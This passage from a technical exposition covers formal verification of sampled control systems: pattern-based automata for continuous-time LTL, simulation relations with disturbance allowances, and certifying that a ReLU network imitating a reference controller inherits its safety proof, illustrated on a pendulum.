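1. Within a period, a trajectory does not cross the border of the same proposition twice.
2. Within a period, at most one proposition changes its truth value.

Without the first, a proposition could hold at both ends of a period but not in the middle, or only in the middle, and neither case fits the four patterns. The second is needed to combine propositions. If p has pattern Z and q has pattern E in the same period, whether "p and q" is ever true depends on which changed first, which the patterns do not record.

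A short sampling period satisfies the second assumption if the borders are far enough apart. The pendulum's borders at 0.25 and 1 are 0.75 apart, so any τ up to about 0.64 is short enough. The first assumption is harder to satisfy, because even a slow vehicle can clip the corner of a region. Pruekprasert and Eberhart suggest proving it with a barrier function, a function of the state that decreases steadily once the trajectory has crossed the border. The pendulum satisfies the first assumption without a barrier function because it only moves towards zero.

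The specification also needs a new translation, because the standard one relies on a next step, which continuous time doesn't have. The standard translation turns an LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. It unrolls "φ until ψ" into "ψ now, or φ now and 'φ until ψ' at the next step". Pruekprasert and Eberhart instead use a table of consistent patterns. For instance, if φ has pattern A and ψ has pattern N, "φ until ψ" must have pattern A or N, because nothing that could change its truth happens during the period. Later periods determine which one it has. The accepting states rule out runs in which "φ until ψ" stays true forever while ψ never holds.

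The worked example is a surveillance drone over an area of 33 by 33 metres. It flies at 4 metres per second in a direction set by its current cell, and disturbances change its speed by up to 0.1 metres per second and its direction by up to 0.08 radians. With cells 1 metre wide and a period of 1 second, the finite model has 1,089 states. The drone covers at most 4.1 metres in a period, and the borders that define two of the regions are 4.11 metres apart, so the layout only just satisfies the condition for the second assumption.

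Pruekprasert and Eberhart checked nine specifications on a laptop. "Always stay out of the red zone" took 1.3 seconds, and "visit the green region again and again" took 5.2 seconds. The two longest, which combine avoiding the red zone with reaching other regions, took nearly 90 seconds each, more than half of it spent building the automaton. One of them has ten subformulas, and the program tried all 4^10 (about a million) assignments of patterns to these subformulas before discarding the useless ones. Building the model of the drone took less than a second. The running time here therefore depends mainly on the length of the formula, although Pruekprasert and Eberhart describe their program as a simple baseline and expect that it can be made faster.

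### Comparing the costs

For the pendulum with τ = 0.1 and cells of width 0.04, the three approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Cells counted as inside the target band | Start at x = 1 | What one has to prove about the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One margin for all states | up to 0.16 | fails | a bound on the speed |
| Labels from each cell's own step | up to 0.24 | passes | where each cell can go during the whole period |
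| AP-observation automata | up to 0.24 | passes | at most one border crossing per period |

The single margin is the easiest to use. It needs only one number and works with any standard model checker, so it is a sensible first attempt when the specification is loose enough to tolerate the margin. Labels from each cell's own step also work with standard checkers, but they require reachable sets for the whole period, not just its end. Many reachability programs compute these sets anyway. For a specification like the pendulum's, these labels look like the best trade-off.

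AP-observation automata need a special translation and two assumptions that can be hard to establish, but they keep the steps in which a proposition changes. This matters when a specification depends on the order of events and the regions are small compared with the distance the system covers in one sampling period.

### Common errors

Peper and colleagues list mistranslating the specification as one of four typical errors made by inexperienced model-builders. The errors below can let an unsafe system pass verification.

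- Strengthening a proposition underneath a negation. The safety half for the pendulum could also read "always not (|x| > 1)". Strengthening |x| > 1 by 0.058 gives |x| > 1.058, and the formula then accepts a pendulum at 1.05. The margin has to apply to the statement "not (|x| > 1)" as a whole.
- Labelling a cell by its centre without a margin. In a grid of width 0.1, the cell from 0.2 to 0.3 has its centre at 0.25 and would count as inside the target band, although half of it is outside.
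- Allowing for time but not for space, or the reverse. The pendulum needs 0.058 for the time between samples and another 0.02 for the cells.
- Using the speed of a different loop. Under sample-and-hold control, the command stays at -2 for a whole period after x = 1 while the pull of gravity weakens, so the top speed is 1.23 instead of 1.16. The required margin rises only from 0.058 to 0.061, but a proof that uses the smaller value is not valid for the held controller.
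- Leaving exits from the state space unlabelled, so that the check skips them. In the earlier paper, Liu adds one extra state that stands for everything outside X, together with a proposition "in" that is false only there, and adds "always in" to the specification.

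## Simulation relations with an allowance for disturbance

The pendulum's samples have to satisfy "always |x| ≤ 0.942, and eventually always |x| ≤ 0.192" from every starting state with |x| ≤ 0.9. There are infinitely many such states, so nobody can check the runs one at a time. A simulation relation makes it possible to check a simpler system and carry the result back. (The term has nothing to do with simulating a system on a computer.)

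### Matching every step

Let S be the sampled transition system and T a simpler one. T simulates S if there is a set of pairs (x, y), with x a state of S and y a state of T, that meets three conditions:

- Start: every initial state x of S has a partner y that is an initial state of T.
- Step: if x and y are partners and S has a transition from x to x', then T has a transition from y to some partner y' of x'.
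- Labels: if x and y are partners, every proposition that is true at y is also true at x.

The label condition works in only one direction. This is enough because the translated specification contains no negations, so a proposition missing at y means only that T guarantees nothing about it.

For the pendulum with τ = 0.1, the state of T can be a single number y, an upper bound on the pendulum's distance from zero. It starts at 0.9, and each step multiplies it by e^(-0.1), or about 0.905. The partners of y are all x with |x| ≤ y, and a proposition such as |x| ≤ 0.192 is true at y if y ≤ 0.192. The start and label conditions clearly hold. The step condition holds because the pendulum's distance from zero shrinks by at least the same factor in each period.

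T has only one run, which begins 0.9, 0.814, 0.737. The run never exceeds 0.942 and stays below 0.192 from the sixteenth step onwards, so T satisfies the specification.

### Why the result carries over

Suppose T simulates S and satisfies a negation-free formula φ. The proof that S satisfies φ has four steps.

1. Take any run x0, x1, x2 and so on of S. By the start condition, x0 has a partner y0 among the initial states of T.
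2. Build a matching run. If xi and yi are partners, the step condition provides a transition of T from yi to a partner of x(i+1). Repeating this forever gives an infinite run of T.
3. Compare labels. At every position, each proposition that is true in T's run is also true in S's run.
4. T's run satisfies φ, and making more propositions true cannot make a negation-free formula false. For "φ until ψ", for example, the position where ψ holds in T's run also works for S's run, and φ still holds at every position before it. The other operators are similar.

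The run in the first step was arbitrary, so every run of S satisfies φ. For the pendulum, checking one run of T is therefore enough to establish φ for all starting states.

Liu proves a version of this theorem for controller design, also by building the matching run. He adds that the argument covers all linear-time properties, meaning any requirement that can be stated as a set of permitted label sequences. This is true if partners have equal labels, but with the one-way condition it can fail for a requirement such as "p is never true", because p may be true in S where T's label omits it.

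### What does not carry over

A coarser T shows the limits. Give it two states, "outside" and "inside" the band |x| ≤ 0.192. From "outside" it can stay or move to "inside", and from "inside" it can only stay. This T also simulates the pendulum, but it has a run that stays outside forever. Two things follow:

- A property of S can fail in T. The pendulum always ends up inside the band, but this T does not.
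- The existence of a run in T proves nothing about S. "Some run stays outside forever" is true of T and false of the pendulum.

If every label sequence of S is also one of T, then all LTL properties of T hold for S, but T need not simulate S. For example, suppose S moves from its start to a middle state, and from there either left or right. T has two middle states, one leading only left and the other only right. Both systems produce the same label sequences, but neither middle state of T can match the middle state of S, because each leads in only one of the two directions.

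If every state of S has exactly one successor, simulation cannot fail when the property holds. In that case, we can make a state x of S and a state y of T partners whenever T has a run from y whose labels match those of the run from x. After one step along both runs, the new states are again partners, so the step condition holds. For an undisturbed closed loop, simulation therefore requires only matching label sequences. Once a disturbance gives states several successors, simulation can fail even though the property holds.

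### Fixed controllers and controllers still to be designed

When a trained network is in the loop, it sets the control input, so there is no input left to choose during a run. If a state has several successors, the specification must hold whichever one occurs, and ordinary simulation covers exactly this case.

In controller design, the controller chooses only some of the branching, and Pola and Tabuada show what goes wrong if a relation treats all of it alike. In their example x' = -2x + 2uv, the controller picks u between 1 and 2, and a disturbance v varies between 0.4 and 1. (Their printed equation omits the second factor of 2, but their numbers are correct only if it is included.) A symbolic model with the states 0, 1 and 2 represents the system to within 0.6. The task is to get from 0 to state 1 or 2 of the model in one time unit, which requires x to reach at least 0.4.

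Under constant inputs, x ends at about 0.865·u·v. With u = 1, x reaches 0.865 if v = 1 but only 0.346 if v = 0.4, so this choice can fail. With u = 2, x reaches at least 0.692 for every disturbance. Ordinary matching treats u and v as one combined label, so the model contains a successful transition for each choice of u and does not show that u = 1 succeeds only for some disturbances.

Alternating simulation treats the choice of input separately from the possible outcomes of that input. If state x of S is related to state y of T, then for every input available at y there must be an input at x such that each possible outcome in S has a matching outcome in T. If a fixed controller leaves only one input at each state, this condition becomes ordinary simulation.

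Controller design also depends on what the controller can observe. In a small example by Liu, two real states share one model state, but one needs action b to reach the goal and the other needs action a. Alternating simulation permits this, but the controller then has to observe the real state, not just the model state. Feedback refinement, a stricter relation, requires the same action to work for all real states that share a model state.

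*Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (Calbert, Girard and Jungers, 2024) proves that each relation of this kind corresponds to its own way of connecting the model's controller to the plant. The relation holds exactly when that connection works for every controller designed on the model. Feedback refinement allows the simplest connection, a lookup of the current cell, but this produces only piecewise constant controllers. A typical ReLU network controller does not have this form because its output varies within a cell, but this does not prevent verification.

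### Letting every target move

The relations so far assume an exact model. To allow for error, Ferlez and colleagues define the δ-perturbed transition system. It has the same states and inputs as S, and a transition from x to x' whenever S has a transition from x to some state within δ of x'. With δ = 0.01, the pendulum can move from 1 to any state between 0.882 and 0.902, instead of only to 0.892.

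This is a special case of an uncertain transition system, in which Liu allows any additional transitions that use inputs the state already has. He also compares it with an earlier approach that has one margin for the state where a transition starts and another for the state where it ends.

T simulates S with disturbance allowance δ if T simulates the δ-perturbed version of S. Ferlez and colleagues call this abstract disturbance simulation. It is abstract because the model has no separate disturbance input. The model instead treats a gust of wind, a rounding error or a controller error as a shift in the target, and the relation covers any combination of them that moves the target by at most δ.

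The perturbed system has no transitions to targets outside X, so the relation would ignore such exits. (δ, τ) positive invariance rules them out.

To allow for disturbance in the pendulum's simple T, one only has to add δ at each step:

next y = e^(-0.1)·y + δ

If |x| ≤ y, the pendulum's shifted target is at most e^(-0.1)·|x| + δ from zero, so the step condition still holds. With δ = 0.01, the run of T falls from 0.9 towards 0.105 and stays below 0.192 from the 23rd step onwards, instead of the 16th, and every perturbed run of the pendulum satisfies the sampled specification.

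In general, y settles at δ / (1 - e^(-0.1)), or about 10.5·δ. Even without a time margin, δ must be at most about 0.024 for this T to prove that the samples end up within 0.25 of zero. The limit for safety is much higher, since the interval [-1, 1] passed the invariance test with δ = 0.1. With this δ, a shift of 0.1 away from zero in every period can hold the pendulum at about 0.94 forever, so that it stays safe but never reaches the target band.

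### A distance condition that breaks an equivalence

The original definition, by Ferlez and colleagues, requires related states to be at most δ apart, measured in a space that contains the states of both systems, and has no label condition. They state that disturbance 0 gives the usual notion of simulation, and that T simulates S under disturbance δ exactly when T simulates the δ-perturbed system under disturbance 0.

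Only half of this is true under the definition as written. When δ = 0, partners must be at distance 0, so they are the same state. T must then contain every state of S, which is impossible if T is finite and S is a continuous system.

Two examples for the pendulum show the consequences:

- Let T be a grid of 50 cells of width 0.04, represented by their centres, with enough transitions to cover the perturbed motion. The partner of each x is the centre of its cell, at most 0.02 away. T simulates S under disturbance 0.02, but not the perturbed system under disturbance 0, because most states of S are not centres.
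- The one-number system y simulates the perturbed pendulum in the usual sense. However, x = 0 and y = 0.9 are partners, and they are 0.9 apart, so the relation breaks the distance condition for δ = 0.01.

Only the right-to-left implication holds, because if T simulates the perturbed system with identical partners, the same relation also meets the weaker condition that partners be within δ.

The simplest fix is to drop the distance condition and compare labels. Simulation under disturbance δ is then defined as ordinary simulation of the perturbed system, so the equivalence is trivial. If the distance condition is kept, T's labels must be strengthened by a margin of δ, because a state of S can be as far as δ from its related state in T.

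### Disturbing the landing state or the velocity

The perturbed transition system shifts the state at the end of a period. A physical disturbance such as wind acts throughout the period. Liu models it by allowing the velocity to be off by up to δ in any direction at every instant:

x' in f(x, u) + δB

Here B is the set of all vectors of length at most 1. A velocity disturbance of size δ shifts the landing state by at most

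δ·(e^(Lτ) - 1) / L

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity with respect to the state. To derive this, start a disturbed and an undisturbed trajectory from the same state. The gap g between them is zero at first. It grows at a rate of at most L·g + δ, because the difference in position changes the velocity by up to L·g and the disturbance adds up to δ. Solving g' = L·g + δ gives the formula.

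For L = 1 and τ = 0.1, the factor is 0.105, slightly more than τ because the plant can amplify a gap that opens early in the period.

L depends on the type of control. Under sample-and-hold, both trajectories have the same constant input during the period, so L is the plant's constant, which is 1 for the pendulum. Under continuous feedback, the controller also reacts to the gap g between the trajectories, so L is the loop's combined constant of 3, which does not account for the direction of the feedback. The gap actually grows at a rate of at most -g + δ, which gives a factor of 1 - e^(-τ).

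| How the landing shift is bounded | Factor for τ = 0.1 | Factor for τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample-and-hold, L = 1 | 0.105 | 1.72 |
| Continuous feedback, L = 3 | 0.117 | 6.36 |
| Continuous feedback, using the pull towards zero | 0.095 | 0.63 |

The choice of bound makes little difference at short sampling periods, but at τ = 1 the bound from the constants is ten times the one that uses the direction of the feedback.

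Conversely, a velocity disturbance of size δ can produce any landing shift up to δ·(1 - e^(-Lτ)) / L, provided that the trajectory stays inside X. When the disturbed and undisturbed trajectories are a distance g apart, the disturbance must in the worst case use L·g of its size to cancel the plant's reaction to that gap, which leaves δ - L·g to widen it. For L = 1 and τ = 0.1, the disturbance can therefore produce every landing shift up to 0.095·δ and none above 0.105·δ.

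A landing shift does not determine the path between samples, so conclusions about continuous time require the velocity version of the disturbance. Under continuous feedback, the pendulum's allowance of 0.01 covers velocity disturbances up to 0.01 / 0.0952, or about 0.105. These disturbances raise the top speed from 1.16 to about 1.26 and the time margin from 0.058 to 0.063, so the samples have to end up within 0.187 of zero instead of 0.192. The run of T is also below 0.187 from the 23rd step onwards, so the specification holds for the disturbed pendulum in continuous time.

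### Keeping two systems close

Several related notions measure how much two systems can differ. Approximate simulation requires their outputs to stay within some ε of each other, and formulas transfer from one system to the other if the labels have a margin of ε.

Approximate bisimulation requires the matching to work in both directions, which is much more demanding. Pola and Tabuada prove that the unstable system x' = x has no approximately bisimilar model with countably many states. In such a model, two different states of the system would have to share a model state, and every later model state would have to stay close to both of their trajectories, even though these move apart without limit. One-way simulation avoids this problem because the model can have extra transitions that S need not match.

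One way to prove that two systems' outputs stay close is to find a simulation function V of their states. V must be at least as large as the distance between the outputs, and it must decrease whenever it exceeds a threshold that depends on the simpler system's input. The distance between the outputs then never exceeds the larger of V's initial value and the threshold's largest value. In *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020) add a disturbance term to the threshold. For linear systems, they show that the usual simulation function still works and give a formula for the new bound. For general nonlinear systems, finding V is difficult with or without disturbance.

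Their linear result applies to the pendulum if one treats its nonlinearity as part of the disturbance:

x' = -x + (sin x - x) + d

For |x| ≤ 0.9, the term in brackets is at most 0.117 in absolute value. If the simpler system is y' = -y and both systems start at the same state, then by the formula x stays within 0.117 + |d| of y at all times. Since y goes to zero, this proves that the pendulum reaches the target band for disturbances up to about 0.133, which is just over half the true limit of 0.253.

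Kurtz and colleagues also cover sudden kicks separated by a minimum time, such as those a legged robot receives when its feet hit the ground. A landing shift resembles a kick that occurs once per period.

*Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System* (2023), a study of a benchmark power grid, reduces the error by also feeding the real system's disturbance into the simpler one. In the pendulum example, changing the simpler system to y' = -y + d would cancel the disturbance from the gap and leave only 0.117. But this requires measuring the disturbance, and the simpler system must then meet the specification despite it.

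Other notions relax different parts of the match between two systems. Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2008) use two tolerances, ε for observations and δ for transition labels, so δ is not a disturbance allowance. Prabhakar and Liu (2021), in *Simulation Relations for Abstraction-based Robust Control of Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, define three notions of robust controller for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete jumps.

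### When the disturbance comes from a neighbour

Alternating bisimulation lets one choose a disturbance in one system to match the disturbance in the other. *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) argues that this is unrealistic because a designer does not control the disturbances. The problem is most obvious in a network of systems, where the disturbance acting on one component is the state of another.

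*Compositional Construction of Finite State Abstractions for Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) instead uses disturbance bisimulation, in which related states must stay related for every pair of disturbances that are close enough to each other. The paper measures this closeness with a distance on disturbances, separate from the distance on states.

Suppose two pendulums are coupled, so that each adds 0.2 times its own position to the other's velocity. Each has a model whose position may be off by up to 0.1. This error can make the velocity in the other pendulum's model wrong by up to 0.02. Over a period of 0.1, feedback shrinks a position error of 0.1 to 0.0905, and the velocity error adds at most 0.0019. The new position error is at most 0.0924, so both models stay within the tolerance of 0.1, which leaves 0.0076 for rounding to a grid.

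*Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* proves that such relations for the components combine into one for the whole network, even if the components influence each other in a loop. For its finite models, it assumes input-to-state stability, which means that bounded disturbances have bounded effects and the influence of the initial state fades. The network must also be weakly coupled. In the pendulum example, the gap might not shrink if the coupling were 1 or more.

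Abstract disturbance simulation is simpler because it has no second disturbance to match. It suits a single closed loop with errors of known size, but it does not track how an error in one component affects the next.

| Relation | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | an exact model and a fixed controller | every LTL property of T holds for S |
| Alternating simulation | inputs that the designer can choose | a controller designed on T works on S |
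| Abstract disturbance simulation | target shifts of at most δ | LTL properties of T hold for S despite the shifts |
| Approximate simulation | a simulation function and no disturbance | outputs stay within ε |
| Robust approximate simulation | a simulation function and a bound on the disturbance | outputs stay within a larger ε |
| Disturbance bisimulation | distances on both states and disturbances | relations between components combine across a network |

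The guarantees about LTL assume suitable labels.

### Writing the specification as a transition system

In the pendulum example, proving that T simulates S and checking the formula on T were separate tasks. Ferlez and colleagues combine them by encoding the specification itself as a transition system, T_spec, whose runs are all acceptable. The closed loop then meets the specification if T_spec simulates it.

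This works well for safety requirements. For "always |x| ≤ 1", T_spec needs only one state, labelled |x| ≤ 1, with a transition to itself. More complicated safety requirements need more states to record what has happened so far, and T_spec has no transition for a forbidden step.

"Eventually" is harder because a finite T_spec that allows a run to stay outside the target band for any finite time also allows a run that never reaches it. If T_spec has n states, a wait of more than n steps must visit some state twice, and T_spec can repeat the steps between the two visits forever. To exclude such a run, a finite T_spec has to impose a deadline. For the pendulum, it could count down from 16 to 0 and then allow only states inside the band.

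Meeting a deadline is a stronger requirement than "eventually", and some systems satisfy only the weaker one. With x' = x·(1 - x), every trajectory that starts between 0 and 1 is eventually above 0.5. Reaching 0.5 takes 4.6 time units from 0.01 and 9.2 from 0.0001, and the time grows without bound as the starting state approaches 0, so no single deadline works for all starting states.

An infinite T_spec can solve this by letting the countdown begin at any whole number, so that each starting state can be paired with a large enough number. More generally, if every state of S has exactly one run, T_spec can encode any LTL formula by having a separate starting state for each permitted label sequence.

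This approach fails under disturbance because the countdown in T_spec is set at the start of the run, before the disturbance is known. Suppose p is true at first, and a disturbance may make it false once, at any time, after which it is true forever. Every run satisfies "eventually always p", but however long the countdown is, the disturbance may come after it ends. The countdown version of T_spec therefore does not simulate the system, even though the system satisfies the property.

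For requirements like the pendulum's "eventually always", it is therefore better to use simulation only to replace S with a simpler T, and then check the formula on T with a Büchi automaton. The automaton's acceptance condition can rule out waiting forever without setting a deadline, which the transitions of a finite T_spec cannot do.

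## Carrying a proof from a reference controller to a neural network

Abstract disturbance simulation was designed for replacing a controller that meets the specification, perhaps a simple linear law or a slow optimisation program, with a neural network trained to imitate it. The network never matches this reference controller exactly, so the proof for the reference does not apply to it. But if that proof includes a disturbance allowance δ, a close enough imitation can use up the allowance and still meet the specification, with no margin left.

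R is the reference controller, N is the neural network (which may now be any ReLU network), and μ is the largest difference between their outputs anywhere in the state set X. For the pendulum, R is the linear law -2x. With τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, every perturbed run of the closed loop under R satisfies the sampled specification.

### How far the loops drift apart in one period

Start both loops from the same state and call the gap between their trajectories g. Ferlez and Shoukry bound it in three steps.

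1. The plant's Lipschitz constants limit how fast the gap can grow: g' is at most K_x·g plus K_u times the difference between the two inputs.
2. One input is N at the network's current state and the other is R at the reference's current state. Moving N from the first state to the second changes its output by at most K_N·g, where K_N is the network's Lipschitz constant. Replacing N by R at that second state changes the output by at most μ.
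3. Together these give g' ≤ (K_x + K_u·K_N)·g + K_u·μ. Grönwall's inequality, a standard bound on quantities that grow in this way, then limits the gap after one period to K_u·μ·τ·e^((K_x + K_u·K_N)τ).

The network therefore lands within δ of the reference if

K_u·μ·τ·e^((K_x + K_u·K_N)τ) < δ.

The second step compares N with R only along the reference's trajectory, which stays in X. A bound on μ over X is therefore enough, even though we do not yet know where the network's trajectory goes.

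For a network with K_N = 2, the exponent is 3·0.1, and the condition allows μ up to about 0.074. Other ways of bounding the same gap give different limits:

| Bound on the gap | Largest μ for τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Grönwall, K_N = 6 | 0.050 |
| Grönwall, K_N = 2 | 0.074 |
| Exact solution of the equation for g, K_N = 2 | 0.086 |
| Both controllers under sample-and-hold | 0.095 |
| Continuous feedback, using the pull towards zero | 0.105 |

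Under sample-and-hold, K_N drops out because both controllers read the same state at the start of the period. The last row, which treats the network's error as a velocity disturbance on the reference's loop, doesn't need K_N either. The earlier result for velocity disturbances up to 0.105 also covers the time between samples. This route is better when the reference is known explicitly. Ferlez and Shoukry use only Lipschitz constants because they wanted a condition that works for an unknown reference.

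### Why one period is enough

Over two time units, the Grönwall bound on the distance between the pendulum's trajectories is about 60, which is too large to be useful. The proof avoids this problem by restarting the comparison in every period.

The reference controller takes the pendulum from 0.9 to 0.805 in one period. Suppose the network takes it from 0.9 to 0.81. This is within 0.01 of 0.805, so the step from 0.9 to 0.81 is a transition of the δ-perturbed reference system. The second period starts at 0.81, and the network again lands within 0.01 of where the reference would go from there. Every step of the network's run is therefore a step of the perturbed system, so the reference's proof already covers the whole infinite run. The simulation relation here relates each state to itself.

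The system's state under the network controller must also stay in X at the sampling instants. This follows from (δ, τ) positive invariance, because the reference controller brings the state to a point in X more than δ from the boundary at the next sampling instant, so any state within δ of that point is also in X.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The test rejects the controller -3x because it differs from -2x by 1 at the ends of the range, even though it brings the pendulum back faster. Even for close imitations, the condition allows less error than the pendulum can tolerate. If the samples only have to end up within 0.25 of zero, the largest usable δ is about 0.024, which allows an error of 0.176 when K_N = 2, while the pendulum tolerates 0.253.

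### Certifying the error over the whole state set

Training minimises an average error over a finite set of examples, while μ is a maximum over infinitely many states, so the average error can be small even when μ is large. For example, adding three units to a network that computes -2x can produce a spike 1 high and 0.002 wide at x = 0.5. The average error over [-1, 1] is then only 0.0005. But at the top of the spike the control input is zero and gravity pushes the pendulum outwards, so under continuous feedback a pendulum that starts at 0.9 gets stuck just above 0.5. A test on 1,000 random states misses the spike more than a third of the time.

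Trained networks show milder versions of this. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy function of one variable. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as much. They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples that any training method needs, no matter how it chooses them, to reproduce every ReLU network of a given size to within a given error everywhere. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights of at most 2 and an error of 1/1024, this bound exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

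That result concerns target functions about which little is known except that some network can represent them. It is less discouraging for controllers because a reference controller often has a formula or a small Lipschitz constant, and the finished network's weights can be inspected.

One method combines the training data with Lipschitz constants. If the error is at most e at every training state, and every state in X lies within r of a training state, then

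μ ≤ e + (K_R + K_N)·r

where K_R is the reference's Lipschitz constant. For the pendulum with e = 0.01 and both constants equal to 2, μ stays below 0.074 if r is at most 0.016, which takes 63 evenly spaced states. The spiked network has a constant of about 1,000, so the formula would demand about 16,000 states, and some of these would land in the spike. The cost grows quickly with dimension. At the same spacing, two state variables need about 4,000 training states and six need about 60 billion.

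*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) turns a bound of this type into an algorithm that computes how dense the training set must be. It also modifies the training, partly by using information on how the reference's output changes with the state. In simulations, the modified training produced networks with smaller Lipschitz constants, which needed fewer data points.

A second method computes the worst error, the largest difference between N and R, exactly. If the reference R is piecewise affine, one can find this error by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit of the network gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not. The plant does not appear in the program, so it can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but solving times can grow exponentially with the number of units.

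*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) applies this to linear plants. If the worst error is no larger than the input disturbance the reference tolerates, the network drives the state into a target set, where a linear law takes over. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) also computes the exact Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two controllers. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) aims to reduce the solving time. It can describe the reference by the optimality conditions of the problem the reference solves, so nobody has to write the reference out piece by piece. General-purpose algorithms that bound a network's output can also certify μ.

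### References with a margin built in

All this requires a known δ for the reference, so the reference is usually designed around one. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller solves an optimisation problem at every step to plan a sequence of inputs over some horizon, then applies only the first. This works well but can be too slow for small onboard computers, so MPC is the controller that neural networks are most commonly trained to imitate.

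Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, choose the permitted network error first. They then design the MPC to be robust against it, and finally train a network on data dense enough to guarantee the error. In the planning problem they shrink the input limits by the error ε, and the state limits n steps ahead by

L_u·ε·(1 + L_x + L_x² + ... + L_x^(n-1))

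where L_x and L_u bound how strongly one step responds to changes in the state and the input. The network then inherits two guarantees. The planning problem, once solvable, stays solvable, and the state approaches its target up to a deviation that depends on the error. They illustrate the method in simulation on a chemical reactor with four state variables.

An earlier approach tests the trained network statistically and gathers more data if the network fails, so its conclusion has some probability of being wrong. Alsmeier and colleagues replace the test with a deterministic bound computed from data coverage and Lipschitz constants, and do not require the reference controller to be Lipschitz everywhere.

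This approach leaves a smaller usable set of states. For the pendulum with held inputs, τ = 0.1 and an error of 0.074, the limit on |x| twenty steps ahead shrinks from 1 to about 0.53. Deviations add up over the horizon because the plan does not account for feedback corrections. Restarting the comparison in every period avoids this accumulation but requires a separate proof that the reference withstands a shift of δ in each period.

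### How large the network has to be

So far the network was given. Ferlez and Shoukry originally asked a different question: how large must a network be so that some choice of weights is certain to work? Their answer uses a special type of ReLU network, the two-level lattice network. It computes

max over i of (min over j in s_i of ℓ_j(x))

where the ℓ_j are affine functions and each s_i is a set of indices. For example, a version of the pendulum's controller that limits its output to between -1 and 1 is max(min(-2x, 1), -1). It has three affine functions and two sets.

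Every continuous piecewise affine function can be written in this form, and *AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) shows how to build it from ReLU units. The larger of two numbers a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a - b|/2, and |z| equals relu(z) + relu(-z), so a network with four units can compute it. For longer lists, the network takes the larger number in each pair and repeats this on the results until one number remains. A lattice network that is larger than necessary can still compute the same function if its spare parts duplicate existing ones. They should not be set to zero, because a zero can change the result of a minimum.

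The size therefore depends on the number of affine pieces, and one only has to count how many are needed to approximate every possible reference whose Lipschitz constant is at most K. The construction of 2021 works as follows:

1. Lay a grid with spacing η ≤ μ/(3K) over X, and give the network the reference's value at each grid point.
2. Cut each n-dimensional cube of the grid into n! simplexes, one for each way of ordering the coordinates by size. A square falls into two triangles and a cube into six tetrahedra.
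3. On each simplex, use the affine function that matches the values at its n + 1 corners. Neighbouring cubes are cut in the same way along their shared face, so the pieces join up.

With the extent of X defined as its largest width along any axis, this gives at most

n!·⌈extent/η + 2⌉^n

pieces for each output of the controller. The number depends on K but not on the reference itself, which can remain unknown.

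The 2020 version, by Ferlez and colleagues, holds the output constant on a smaller cube inside each grid cell and interpolates across the gaps, which takes many more pieces. Its formula, for a controller with m outputs, is

m·n!·(sum over k from 1 to n of 2^(2k-1)/(n-k)!)·(extent/η)^n

with η ≤ μ/(6K). Here μ also includes the change in the controllers' outputs as the state moves during a period, and the approximation itself may use only a third of it. For one output, the factor before (extent/η)^n is 2 for one state variable, 20 for two and 246 for three. In the 2021 formula it is 1, 2 and 6.

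### What the formulas give for the small pendulum

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the 2020 formula requires about 83 affine pieces, although the reference -2x has only one. It also sets the sampling period to about 0.017. Since δ is the shift allowed in each period, the pendulum can be shifted by 0.01 every 0.017 time units. This can hold it more than 0.5 away from zero, so the reference no longer meets the second half of the specification. At such short periods, the reference meets the specification only if δ is at most about 0.002, for which the formula gives roughly 190 pieces.

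The 2021 theorem does not fix the period τ. With τ = 0.1, it gives 200 pieces, but its printed condition contains a slip. The exponent uses 2K as the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, whereas the proof only establishes 3K. With 3K, the count rises to 244.

These numbers are high partly because the theorem must cover every law with a Lipschitz constant of 2, including ones that zigzag between grid points. But the counting also overestimates what these laws require. In one dimension, straight-line interpolation between grid points has an error of at most K·η/2 and is no steeper than the reference, so 27 pieces are enough for every such law.

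The number of state variables, n, is an exponent in the 2021 formula, so the number of pieces grows rapidly with it. With 200 grid intervals per axis, the formula gives 80,000 pieces for two state variables and 48 million for three. Ferlez and Shoukry suggest looking for ways to divide the state space into fewer pieces, and for other architectures that need fewer units for the same function.

The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, so one still has to certify μ for the trained network. After that, the architecture doesn't matter, because the one-period argument holds for any ReLU network. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing a network size before training than for verification. Even for that use, one has to know that a reference controller with a given δ and K exists, which is hard to establish without already having the controller.

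### The inverted-pendulum experiment

Ferlez and colleagues illustrated the 2020 theorem on their two-variable pendulum, with angle and angular velocity between -1 and 1. The mass is 0.5 kg, the rod is 0.5 m long and the input lies between -6 and 6. Their formula gave these sizes, among others:

| μ | δ | Period τ | Affine pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.8694 | 0.0098 | 235 |
| 0.2 | 0.1610 | 0.0056 | 720 |
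| 0.1 | 0.0275 | 0.0028 | 2,880 |

They then trained a lattice network with 400 pieces to imitate a controller from Pessoa, a program that designs controllers automatically. The task was to bring the angular velocity to between -0.5 and 0.5 and keep it there, while still keeping the angle between -1 and 1. They simulated the network from two starting states, and it succeeded both times.

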